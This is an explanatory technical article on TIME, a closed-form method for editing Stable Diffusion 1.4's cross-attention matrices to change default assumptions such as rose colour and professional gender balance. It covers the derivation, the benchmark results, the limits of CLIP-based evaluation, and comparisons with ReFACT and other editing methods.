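# TIME: editing a text-to-image model's default assumptions with a closed-form solution

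## How TIME changes what an image model assumes

Text-to-Image Model Editing, or TIME, is a method for changing the visual details that an image generator supplies when a prompt leaves them open. Given the prompt "a pack of roses", a generator will usually draw red roses, although the prompt names no colour. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) calls such a detail an implicit assumption. The user gives TIME a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that describes the wanted result, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME then changes a small share of the generator's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the source prompt produces roughly the picture that the destination prompt produced before. The edit should also make the roses in "a field of roses" blue, but leave a field of poppies red.

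TIME is for a provider who runs an image generator for other people and wants to change its default for all of them. Orgad and colleagues mention a game set in a world where roses are blue, a celebrity who has changed hairstyle since the model's training, and the stereotyped gender of a doctor. The unedited model will draw blue roses if the prompt includes the word "blue", but every user would have to know about the problem and remember the extra word. Retraining on corrected data takes a lot of time and energy. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can make a network lose abilities it had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

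A provider also wouldn't want to remove defaults altogether. In *Correcting Biases and Updating Knowledge in Image Generation Models* (2024), an article from their university, Technion, Orgad and Kawar explain that defaults such as a blue sky allow a short, simple prompt to produce a good picture. The task is to change one default without changing the others.

### From prompt to picture

TIME edits Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available diffusion model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps (50 here), guided by the prompt at each step. Before the first step, a separate network called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each one, called a text embedding. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images, and pads every prompt to 77 token positions.

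The embeddings enter the denoising network through cross-attention, the mechanism that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, added for this purpose. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices that act on text. The key projection W_K turns an embedding c into a key, W_K c, and the value projection W_V turns it into a value, W_V c. The unfinished image supplies a third set of vectors, the queries, one for each region. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, and m for the length of a key, the layer computes

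output = softmax(QKᵀ / √m) V

The product QKᵀ scores every token against every image region. The softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one for each region, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. So the key of "roses" helps determine which regions draw on that word, and its value determines what they receive from it.

Orgad and colleagues chose to edit W_K and W_V because these matrices act only on the text. The keys and values they produce for a given prompt stay the same across images and denoising steps, while the queries change. Two prompts are therefore enough to specify an edit, without example images, and the edit applies at every denoising step of every image.

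This independence is a property of one architecture, and image generators have since moved away from it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how newer models join the text and image vectors into one sequence in which each draws on the other, so the text vectors also carry information about the picture in progress. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) makes the same point about Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, where text embeddings change as they pass through the network. In such models the text keys and values no longer depend on the prompt alone, so the case for editing them, as TIME does, is weaker.

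Researchers were editing layers by formula before TIME. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treated a layer of an image generator as a memory that links input vectors to output vectors, and derived a way to overwrite one link while disturbing the others as little as possible. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to change single facts in a language model, with a method named ROME. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT.

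### Matching the two prompts

TIME first pairs each token in the source prompt ("A", "pack", "of" and "roses") with the same token in the destination prompt. For each source embedding cᵢ, it takes the embedding of the matching destination token, written cᵢ*. It also pairs the markers that open and close each prompt and the padding that follows. It discards the embedding of "blue", which doesn't appear in the source prompt.

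TIME can discard the one word that carries the edit because the text encoder has already spread that word's influence over the embeddings that follow. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trace this to two features of CLIP's encoder. It processes text from left to right, so an embedding depends only on its own token and the ones before it, and nothing prevents the padding from absorbing the meaning of the words. "A", "pack" and "of" come before "blue", so their embeddings are identical in the two prompts. "Roses", the end marker and the padding come after it, so their embeddings in the destination prompt already reflect the colour.

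In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) tested how much of the colour each of these carries by encoding phrases such as "blue apple" and "black sheep", then replacing some of the embeddings with versions from the same phrase without its colour. When they replaced only the object word, the colour still appeared. When they replaced the end marker and the padding instead, the pictures looked more realistic but lost the colour if the combination was unnatural, even though the colour word's own embedding was still in the sequence. Consistent with this, *STEDiff* (2026), a paper on the same encoder, reports that a single end marker yields images similar to those from the full run of end markers that Stable Diffusion uses as padding.

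Yu and colleagues found the padding less important, since masking word embeddings changed the picture far more than masking an equal number of padding embeddings. Both results can be right, because there are usually dozens of padding positions with overlapping content, and masking a few leaves the others in place. Blue roses are also an unusual combination, so the swapping tests suggest that an edit that paired only the word "roses" would lose much of the colour.

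With the pairs in hand, TIME passes each cᵢ* through the old matrices to get the target key and the target value:

kᵢ* = W_K cᵢ*  and  vᵢ* = W_V cᵢ*

TIME's target vectors are the keys and values that the unedited model uses for the matching tokens of the longer destination prompt. ROME and MEMIT have to search for their target vectors by gradient descent. TIME doesn't need this search because the model can already draw what the destination prompt describes. But this means TIME cannot teach a model to draw anything it couldn't draw before the edit.

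### The loss and its solution

Keys and values go through the same calculation separately, so it is enough to write it once, with W for the old matrix, W′ for the new one and vᵢ* for the targets. TIME chooses the W′ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term measures how far the matrix's outputs for the source embeddings are from their targets. The second adds up the squared changes to the matrix's entries, weighted by λ (lambda), a positive number that the user sets. The targets for "a", "pack" and "of" are their current outputs, so their parts of the first term also limit how much the matrix changes.

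With λ above zero the loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function with a single lowest point, where its gradient is zero. Taking the derivative with respect to W′ and dividing by two gives

Σᵢ (W′cᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W′ on the left gives

W′(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ) = λW + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by an inverse isolates W′:

W′ = (λW + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

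The last step requires the matrix λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ to be invertible, which it always is when λ is above zero. For any nonzero vector x, xᵀ(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)x equals λ‖x‖² + Σᵢ (cᵢᵀx)², which is positive because the first term is positive and the second cannot be negative. The matrix therefore sends no nonzero vector to zero, so it is invertible. At λ = 0, the matrix would have no inverse in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because a prompt has only 77 positions, too few to span the 768 dimensions of an embedding. Even for positive λ, Orgad and colleagues found that the solution became numerically unstable below 0.01.

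Statisticians know this calculation as ridge regression centred on a nonzero target. Ordinary ridge regression fits coefficients to data while pulling them toward zero. van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, pull them toward an earlier estimate β₀ instead. They minimise ‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β − β₀‖², and the solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀY + λβ₀). That is TIME's formula transposed, with each row of the old matrix in the place of β₀ and the source embeddings in the place of the data. They also show that the same answer comes from fitting a correction to whatever the earlier estimate got wrong. For TIME, let C have the source embeddings as its columns and let R have the gaps vᵢ* − Wcᵢ. Then

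W′ = W + RCᵀ(λI + CCᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT's update has the same form as TIME's except for one term. Where TIME has λI, Meng and colleagues use a statistic estimated from a large sample of the layer's ordinary inputs. This gives the most protection to the directions most common in normal text, whereas TIME protects all directions equally. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) treat TIME's equal protection as a weakness in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* and replace the uniform penalty with a preservation set, a list of concepts whose outputs should stay as they are.

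One more rearrangement is useful. Because vᵢ* equals Wcᵢ*, the old matrix factors out of the solution:

W′ = W(λI + Σᵢ cᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Everything to the right of W depends only on the two prompts and λ, so it is the same for keys and values in every layer. TIME therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying each text embedding by one fixed matrix before cross-attention, even though it edits many matrices.

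### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two components, W is the identity matrix, and the source prompt has a single embedding, c = (1, 0), whose target is (0.8, 0.6). At λ = 0.1, the formula gives a W′ with rows (0.818, 0) and (0.545, 1). The table shows how the edit affects three inputs, and also gives the result for λ = 10.

| Input | Before the edit | After, λ = 0.1 | After, λ = 10 |
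|---|---|---|---|
| Source (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.818, 0.545) | (0.982, 0.055) |
| Orthogonal vector (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Neighbour (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.491, 1.127) | (0.589, 0.833) |

At λ = 0.1 the source covers ten elevenths of the distance to its target, and at λ = 10 only one eleventh. The orthogonal vector does not move at either setting. The neighbour does move, although it took no part in the edit. With a single source embedding, the correction formula simplifies for any input x to

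W′x = Wx + [cᵀx / (λ + ‖c‖²)] (v* − Wc)

Every input shifts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to cᵀx, its overlap with the source. The neighbour's overlap is 0.6, so it shifts 0.6 times as far as the source.

That shift is the generalisation TIME is meant to produce if the neighbour stands for roses in some other sentence, but it is unwanted spillover if the neighbour stands for poppies. The formula treats both cases the same way because it uses only the overlap. Raising λ does not help, because it shrinks the neighbour's shift and the source's shift by the same factor. A real edit has many source embeddings, and λ then limits changes in some directions more than in others, which leaves a little more room for tuning. A real picture also depends on the softmax and many further layers, so the change in the image need not be proportional to the overlap. The tension between generalisation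 and spillover remains in practice. In the paper's main test, about 69% of images for related prompts took on the edit, and about 68% of those for unrelated prompts stayed free of it.

The example also shows that the effect of λ depends on its size relative to the squared length of the embedding, because the source moves the fraction ‖c‖² / (λ + ‖c‖²) of the way to its target. If c is stretched to length 10 and the target is scaled in proportion, λ = 10 has the effect that λ = 0.1 had before. Source embeddings that point in similar directions add to one another in the sum, which weakens the effect of λ further. This probably explains why the scores in the paper's validation tests hardly changed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 10, although that range makes a large difference in the two-dimensional example, and why some of the gender edits needed a λ in the hundreds of thousands.

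### What an edit takes in practice

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so an edit replaces 32 matrices. Orgad and colleagues report that these hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters and that an edit takes about 0.4 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. Technion gives the share as 1.95%. The two figures agree if the lower one counts the text encoder as part of the model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists about 860 million parameters for the denoising network and 123 million for the text encoder, so either percentage would then come to roughly 19 million. TIME doesn't change the text encoder. The new matrices are the same size as the old ones, so the edited model generates images as fast as before.

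TIME adds three templates, "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", to both the source and destination prompts, and includes the embeddings of all four versions (the original and the three templated ones) in the same sum. Orgad and colleagues chose this setup using a validation set of eight edits, looking for the best balance between generality (how well an edit carries over to related prompts) and specificity (how well it leaves unrelated ones alone). The best combination used the templates, edited keys as well as values, and set λ to 0.1. Their published code lets users change all three settings. For the gender of people in different professions, they dropped the templates and searched for a separate λ for each profession.

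## The authors' tests on visual defaults and gender stereotypes

Orgad and colleagues ran two experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the first, they changed visual defaults such as an object's colour. In the second, they tried to make the model draw men and women equally often in 35 professions.

### The TIMED test set

The authors wrote TIMED, the TIME Dataset, for the first experiment. It contains 147 edits, each with five related prompts that the edit should also change and five unrelated prompts that it should leave alone. For example, an edit that makes dogs green should also make puppies green but leave cats unchanged.

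The unrelated prompts tend to describe things similar to the edited object, which makes the test hard. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) includes a full entry for an edit that turns bears into polar bears. The related prompts ask for a bear in a zoo, on a beach or in a tree, a little bear, or a bear painted in a cubist style. The unrelated prompts ask for a panda, a dog, a cat, a koala and a sloth.

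Orgad and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt, each from a different random starting point, or seed. A version of CLIP then labelled every image by picking the better match from two texts, such as "a cat" and "a green cat". Efficacy is the share of images for the source prompt that CLIP matches to the destination text. Generality is the same share for the related prompts. Specificity is the share of images for the unrelated prompts that CLIP still matches to the plain text. Some of the text pairs are odd, such as "a sloth" and "a polar sloth" in the bear entry.

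Before scoring TIME, Orgad and colleagues removed 43 of the 147 edits. They added the wanted attribute to the related prompts, ran these through the unedited model, and kept an edit only if CLIP recognised the attribute in at least 80% of the images. They did this because TIME can't make a model draw green puppies by default if the model couldn't already draw them when asked.

Filtering the edits this way is a fair way to test the editing step, but the scores cover only the 71% of edits that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already generate and CLIP could already recognise. Success across all 147 would probably have been lower. A provider can run the same check in advance by generating a few images from the destination prompt. Another model would fail on different entries, so the published file of 104 edits is specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

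### Results on the 104 remaining edits

Orgad and colleagues edited a fresh copy of the model for each entry and compared each edited copy with the unedited model and an oracle. The oracle is the unedited model given prompts that state the wanted attribute. On unrelated prompts, the oracle performs the same as the unedited model.

| | Unedited model | TIME | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
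| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | as unedited |

TIME closes 89% of the gap between the unedited model and the oracle on the source prompt, and 69% on related prompts. The oracle's scores partly result from the filtering, since an edit had to pass an oracle test to stay in the set.

TIME's weak point is specificity. Orgad and colleagues claim "minimal effect on unrelated generations" in the abstract, but the share of unrelated images that CLIP labelled as changed rose from 9.9% to 31.7%. They acknowledge a drop in specificity in the body of the paper. The abstract's wording better fits their results for general image quality. To measure this, they divided 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, among the 104 edited models. They computed FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and CLIP score, which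 measures how well each image matches its caption. Both stayed close to the unedited model's values.

These two measures would miss most of the damage that specificity measures. Each edited model generated images for fewer than 300 of the captions, and few of those captions would have involved the edited object or anything like it. Even a badly broken model would have supplied under 1% of the images. So an edit to dogs probably doesn't change pictures of kitchens, but it has a substantial chance of changing pictures of cats.

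Other researchers have reproduced the main result. He et al. ran TIME on the same 104 edits with the same version of CLIP and got 87.2% efficacy, 69.9% generality and 66.5% specificity. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) used a larger version of CLIP, and specificity again fell by about 20 points.

CLIP's handling of colour adds some uncertainty to individual labels. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested it on simple coloured shapes against plain backgrounds. When either the shape or the background was white, grey or black and the other had a hue, CLIP did not attach the colour word to the colourless part. If the same weakness affects realistic pictures, CLIP could match a grey cat on a lawn to "a green cat". Such errors may explain part of the 9.9% that CLIP labelled as changed before any edit. They are less likely to explain the rise to 31.7%, because the same classifier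 scored both models.

Orgad and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the oracle's performance and TIME's success, which they take as evidence that TIME inherits the limits of the model it edits. Some of that correlation may come from CLIP, since an attribute that CLIP recognises poorly would lower both scores.

### Trading generality against specificity

Orgad and colleagues used the eight validation edits to choose TIME's settings. They ranked the options by the harmonic mean of generality (G) and specificity (S), 2GS / (G + S), which is low if either score is low. An unedited model ranks badly because it has almost no generality, despite its high specificity.

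With λ at 0.1 and the prompt templates in use, editing the key matrices as well as the value matrices raised generality from 59.8% to 67.8% and lowered specificity from 69.4% to 65.4%. The harmonic mean rose from 64.2 to 66.6. With only eight edits, a difference that small could be due to chance, but editing both kinds of matrix gave higher generality at nearly every λ tested.

The results for λ are more surprising. The table gives the scores for edits to both kinds of matrix, with templates.

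| λ | Generality | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 62.3% | 63.7 |
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.6 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.5% | 65.6 |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% | 65.5 |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% | 64.8 |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% | 62.0 |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% | 56.6 |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% | 45.8 |

Raising λ was a poor way to protect unrelated prompts. Going from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered generality by 18.5 points and raised specificity by about one point. Specificity rose clearly only at 100,000, where the edit worked in just a third of the images for related prompts. This fits the two-dimensional example, in which a larger λ shrank the wanted and unwanted shifts together. A provider who finds that an edit to dogs has also changed cats can't expect to fix it by raising λ.

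Orgad and colleagues note that minimising the loss step by step would avoid the numerical instability at λ below 0.01, but that would give up the closed-form solution and add more settings to tune. A λ that works well for one model may also not suit another. A study by He and colleagues found that 0.1 failed completely on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, where 50 worked best.

Orgad and colleagues compared TIME with fine-tuning the text encoder by gradient descent to produce the target keys and values. Fine-tuning took ten minutes per edit, while TIME took a fraction of a second. They tried seven strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the best harmonic mean was 52.1, compared with 66.6 for TIME on the same eight edits. At one setting, fine-tuning beat TIME on generality, with 73.9%, but specificity fell to 20.6%. Many of the images no longer looked realistic.

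This was a weak baseline, though. Orgad and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.01, which is high for fine-tuning this kind of network. Also, weight decay normally pulls weights toward zero, whereas TIME's penalty pulls them toward their original values. The comparison shows that this way of fine-tuning damages the model, but a gentler one might have done better.

### Many edits at once

A provider will often want to change more than one default, and TIME can easily do this because its formula can sum over the embeddings of all the edits. Orgad and colleagues applied 82 TIMED edits to one model with λ at 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, so the edits still largely worked when combined. Specificity fell to 47%, meaning CLIP labelled more than half of the images for unrelated prompts as changed.

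Part of that fall may come from the test set, because a prompt used to check one edit for spillover can be the target of another. For example, TIMED has one edit that makes plinths wooden and uses pedestals to check for spillover, and another that makes pedestals wooden. He and colleagues point out that a wooden pedestal is correct after both edits, and they removed such conflicts before running their own test of many edits. Orgad and colleagues removed edits that shared a source prompt but do not mention removing these conflicts. They regard low specificity as an unsolved problem for bulk editing.

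### Gender in 35 professions

In the second experiment, Orgad and colleagues wanted the model to have no default gender for any profession, so that half the figures in each would be women and half men. The blue rose edit had instead replaced one default with another.

They took their professions from an existing list based on United States labour statistics, then adjusted it to fit Stable Diffusion. The list labels tailors as stereotypically female, for example, but the model drew mostly men, so they changed the label to male. They dropped professions for which the model did not draw people, such as accountant. They also dropped "mover" because CLIP could not sort the images for that profession into men and women.

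Each source prompt was the profession, such as "A CEO", and the destination prompt added the less common gender, as in "A female CEO". A full-strength edit would reverse the stereotype, so Orgad and colleagues used λ to control the edit's strength and ran a binary search for each profession to find a value that gave a nearly even split. At each step, they made an edit, generated images for "A photo of a CEO", counted the women, and raised or lowered λ. They then measured the result on five other prompts, which described the person working, laughing, in the workplace, in a painting and as digital art.

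The bias score for a profession is Δ = |F − 50| / 50, where F is the percentage of women. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if every figure has the same gender. The average Δ over the 35 professions fell from 0.57 to 0.28.

Even an unbiased model would be expected to score above zero on this measure. Orgad and colleagues calculated Δ on batches of 40 images (eight seeds for each of the five prompts) and then averaged the batches, and chance alone makes a batch that small somewhat uneven. If each figure's gender were an independent coin flip, the average Δ would be about 0.13. Their oracle, which added "male" or "female" to the prompt at random, scored 0.14. Measured against that floor, TIME removed about two thirds of the removable bias.

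The average combines very different outcomes for individual professions. The table shows the percentage of women for eight of them. For the joint edit, Orgad and colleagues edited all 35 professions in one model with a single λ. Their paper gives the joint result for six of the eight.

| Profession | λ for separate edit | Unedited | Separate edit | Joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 20,000 | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
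| Housekeeper | 0.01 | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| Hairdresser | 150,000 | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| CEO | 60,000 | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| Lawyer | 100,000 | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Teacher | 25,000 | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Construction worker | 17,000 | 1.6% | 11.2% | – |
| Nurse | 30,000 | 100% | 92.0% | – |

Images of farmers ended almost exactly evenly split between men and women. Teachers went from mostly women to mostly men, while nurses and construction workers hardly changed. The search aimed for an even split on "A photo of a nurse", and a λ fitted to that one prompt probably did not suit the other five.

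The number of professions with a Δ of 0.2 or less rose from 8 to 14. But six professions became less balanced, and all six were among the eight that had started in that range. The share of women in images of counsellors, for instance, fell from 55.2% to 34.4%. A provider would do better not to edit professions that are already close to balanced.

The λ values run from 0.01 for housekeepers to a million for clerks, and the strength of the original bias doesn't predict them well. Guards and sheriffs started with similar shares of women, 18.4% and 15.2%, but the search produced a λ of 100 for guards and 43,000 for sheriffs. A provider therefore has to search for each profession's value separately and generate a batch of images at every step, which takes far longer than the edit itself. The results are also sensitive to the tuning. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment on six professions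 with λ values they set by hand, the share of women among housekeepers fell only from 97.2% to 86.7%, and teachers overshot again.

### Spillover between professions and prompts

The joint edit reduced Δ only to 0.48, partly because it used a single λ although the separate edits needed very different values. The edits also affected other professions. Editing software developers to include more women also produced more women among CEOs, and professions with the same stereotype affected one another most. A provider might welcome this side effect from one edit, but with 35 edits the effects add up and become hard to control. In a later test on 35 professions, Gandikota and colleagues measured a similar Δ of 0.44 for TIME.

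Some spillover to related prompts is useful. Editing "physician" also made the model's images of neurologists and surgeons more evenly split between men and women, while "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. Adding "male" or "female" at random to "a pregnant doctor" would produce prompts for a male doctor half the time.

Orgad and colleagues also checked whether the edits interfered with prompts that state a gender. After edits toward men, the share of women in images for prompts such as "a female teacher" fell from 100% to 99.7%. Edits toward women did more harm, lowering the share of men for prompts such as "a male CEO" from 94% to 88.4%.

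The wording of a prompt can affect the share of women in the images as much as the profession does. "A painting of a baker" produced 36% women, while "a baker in the workplace" produced 76%. For designers, the painting prompt produced 76% women and "a designer laughing" produced 16%. A profession can therefore have a Δ near zero because opposite skews in its prompts cancel out, but a user who always asks for paintings would still see a skew.

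Newer models still have this problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion and found that the gender balance varied more with wording in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in version 1.5. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) labelled 15,000 images of hospital staff by hand for *Beyond the Prompt*. With FLUX.1-dev, 5% of surgeons were men when the prompt specified a "beautiful" portrait, and 67% when it specified a "corporate" one. Such words had little effect on Qwen-Image's results. All six models in the study drew every nurse as a woman.

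### How far to trust the gender counts

The profession experiment uses CLIP's gender labels to calculate every percentage and to search for λ. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's labels with human labels on 6,000 images from three newer models. Where people could tell the gender, CLIP agreed with them 95% of the time, but it was right for 97.5% of men and only 90.2% of women. At those rates, CLIP would label about 46% of an evenly split set of images as women, so a search guided by CLIP would end with slightly too many women.

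CLIP also assigns a gender to every image, even those that show no person, several people or no visible face. Lyu and colleagues found that about 12% of the images were of this kind, and that labelling them made CLIP understate the bias of the three models by 4 to 9%. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026), CLIP was 94% accurate on photographs of whole faces, but it identified only half of the women as women when just the area around the eyes was visible. It could therefore misclassify images of nurses in surgical masks.

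Errors of this size can't explain the rise in women among farmers from 2.4% to 49.6%, but they do make small differences between professions unreliable. The teacher result is more doubtful. CLIP classified 84.8% of teachers as women in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Gupta and Brown, using the face-analysis program DeepFace, found that 76 to 83% were men in three generations of the model, starting with version 1.5. Both counts may be right, since the prompts and model versions differed as well as the classifiers. But if a provider's users already see mostly male teachers, an edit toward "a male teacher" makes the imbalance worse.

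Counting men and women also doesn't measure how the model portrays them. The survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024) treats differences in background and objects between pictures of women and men as a separate kind of bias. An edited model could draw equal numbers of male and female CEOs and still put them in different surroundings.

Orgad and colleagues describe their view of gender as narrow. They counted only men and women, and acknowledge that this may exclude and marginalise non-binary people. They were wary of adding a third category because the model would have to give non-binary people some typical appearance, which could create a new stereotype.

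## How TIME compares with editing the text encoder, the prompt or the embeddings

TIME edits the cross-attention layers. A provider can instead edit the text encoder, reword the prompt before encoding, or adjust the embeddings during generation. TIME compares well with these alternatives for changing an attribute such as a colour, but poorly for replacing one person with another or for balancing gender.

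### Editing the text encoder

ReFACT, the method of Arad and colleagues, changes one matrix inside CLIP's text encoder. Orgad and Belinkov, two of TIME's three authors, also co-wrote ReFACT. The method is meant for facts that go out of date, such as who is president of the United States. The user supplies the phrase to edit ("The President of the United States"), the person the model draws now ("Donald Trump") and the person it should draw ("Joe Biden").

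ReFACT first needs an input vector that stands for the phrase. It runs several sentences containing the phrase through the encoder and averages the matrix's inputs at the last word, "States". This average is the key, k. Gradient descent then finds a new output v for that key. The best v brings the encoder's vector for the whole prompt close to its vector for "Joe Biden" and keeps it far from those for "Donald Trump" and some unrelated captions. Finally, ReFACT writes the pair into the old matrix W:

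W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the same kind of statistic that MEMIT uses, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one change. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Any other input x shifts by

[kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k] (v − Wk)

TIME's formula for a single source embedding has the same form as ReFACT's, but uses the plain overlap cᵀx in place of kᵀC⁻¹x. Because of C, an input that shares only common features with the phrase should move less under ReFACT than under TIME. ReFACT is slower because of its gradient search, and an edit takes up to two minutes on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card.

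Arad and colleagues compared the two methods on TIMED and on a new set, RoAD (the Roles and Appearances Dataset). RoAD has 100 edits that either put a new person in a role or make one object look like another, such as making an apple look like an avocado. As in the original TIME experiments, an image counted as a success if CLIP matched it better to the new description than to the old one.

| | TIMED: TIME | TIMED: ReFACT | RoAD: TIME | RoAD: ReFACT |
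|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 83.2% | 98.2% | 52.2% | 93.4% |
| Generality | 64.1% | 88.0% | 42.7% | 86.8% |
| Specificity | 76.0% | 79.2% | 75.4% | 95.4% |

ReFACT performed best on every measure. On RoAD, some of TIME's images were no longer coherent, and its FID (lower is better) was 17.6, compared with 12.7 for the unedited model.

TIME could not run unchanged on RoAD, because it pairs matching tokens, and "The President of the United States" shares none with "Joe Biden". For roles, Arad and colleagues used the destination prompt "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". For appearances, they found no natural pair of prompts, so they edited only the padding. They also tried two versions closer to ReFACT that edited only the end marker. On the ten validation edits, both raised specificity from 79% to about 95%, but generality fell from 42% to 31% in one and to 17% in the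 other. They concluded that ReFACT's advantage comes from the layer it edits.

But the adaptation may have caused some of the damage. The blue roses edit leaves the targets for the opening words unchanged, but in the role edit the name comes first and alters the embedding of every word after it, including "the". An opening "The" has the same embedding in every prompt that starts with it, so giving it a new target disturbs all those prompts.

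TIME did better than ReFACT on faces. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to add glasses to a celebrity, the whole face changed, and editing other layers helped slightly or not at all. TIME preserved the person's features, which matters for one of its original uses, updating a celebrity's hairstyle.

Like TIME, ReFACT relies on what the model can already depict, so it can't put an unfamiliar person into a role. Arad and colleagues suggest first using DreamBooth to fine-tune the model on a few photographs of the person, which ties the face to a special token. ReFACT can then use that token as its target. They tried this only in a preliminary experiment.

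### A retest with a different criterion

Gu, Zhou and colleagues, a separate team, argued in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing* (2024) that the usual test counts some failed edits as successes. For example, a distorted face passes if it looks slightly more like Joe Biden than Donald Trump, even if nobody would recognise it as Biden.

Their replacement, the adaptive CLIP threshold, tests whether an image is close enough to the target. For each test prompt, they generate 50 images by giving the unedited model the wanted description. They use CLIP to score how well each image matches that description, then compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. An image from the edited model passes if it scores at least μ − 2σ. The overall score is the geometric mean of efficacy, generality, specificity and any other measures in the dataset.

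| Overall score | TIMED | RoAD | CAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| TIME | 81.8 | 44.6 | 11.4 |
| ReFACT | 73.7 | 57.1 | 35.2 |
| EMCID | 79.5 | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| MPE | 86.4 | 87.6 | 77.2 |

On TIMED, TIME now ranks above ReFACT. Its efficacy is 84.5%, about the same as in the earlier comparison, while ReFACT's falls from 98.2% to 65.4%. On RoAD, ReFACT's efficacy drops from 93.4% to 39.1%, but it still beats TIME. ReFACT's scores may fall partly because its gradient search, much like the earlier criterion, rewards being closer to the new description than to the old one.

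The new criterion is stricter for people but not for attributes. On TIMED, the unedited model passes for 25.8% of images from source prompts and 50.9% of images from related prompts, compared with 4.3% and 6.2% in Arad and colleagues' test. For example, a picture of red roses is still a fairly good match for "a pack of blue roses". Gu and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing it with labels from humans and two vision-language models, but only on images of people in edited roles. There is therefore strong evidence that many of ReFACT's new faces were poor likenesses, but weaker evidence than the scores imply that TIME beats ReFACT on attributes.

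### Changing an attribute and replacing a person

CAKE, a dataset that Gu and colleagues built for the study, assigns public roles to unrelated celebrities. One edit makes Apple's Tim Cook the president of the United States. The test prompts include paraphrases such as "the U.S. president" and scenes that combine two edited roles. The researchers measure specificity with prompts for things connected with the role, such as the country's flag.

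Using the adaptation from RoAD, TIME reached an efficacy of 3.5%, so its edits almost never produced the new person. They also did some harm to other prompts, lowering specificity from 96.9% to 85.8%. When Gu and colleagues applied ten entries at once, TIME's overall score fell to zero and the edited models often produced pure noise. The score alone could exaggerate the failure, because it is a geometric mean, which is zero if any one measure is zero.

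Conflicting targets may have contributed. If several edits begin with "The", the same embedding receives a different target from each, and the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. Gu and colleagues also don't mention raising λ for the larger batches, whereas Orgad and colleagues raised it to 1,000 for their 82 simultaneous edits. A higher λ might have prevented the noise, but it would not have fixed the single edits.

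Editing an attribute requires a much smaller change than replacing a person. The destination prompt repeats the source prompt with a word added, and most of the picture can stay the same. To replace a person, an edit has to override the face that the model associates with a role, however the prompt names that role. EMCID, which spreads each edit over several layers of the text encoder, reached 82.6% efficacy on CAKE but only 39.4% on paraphrases. Its specificity was 20.0%, so even this stronger edit often changed the flag as well as the president.

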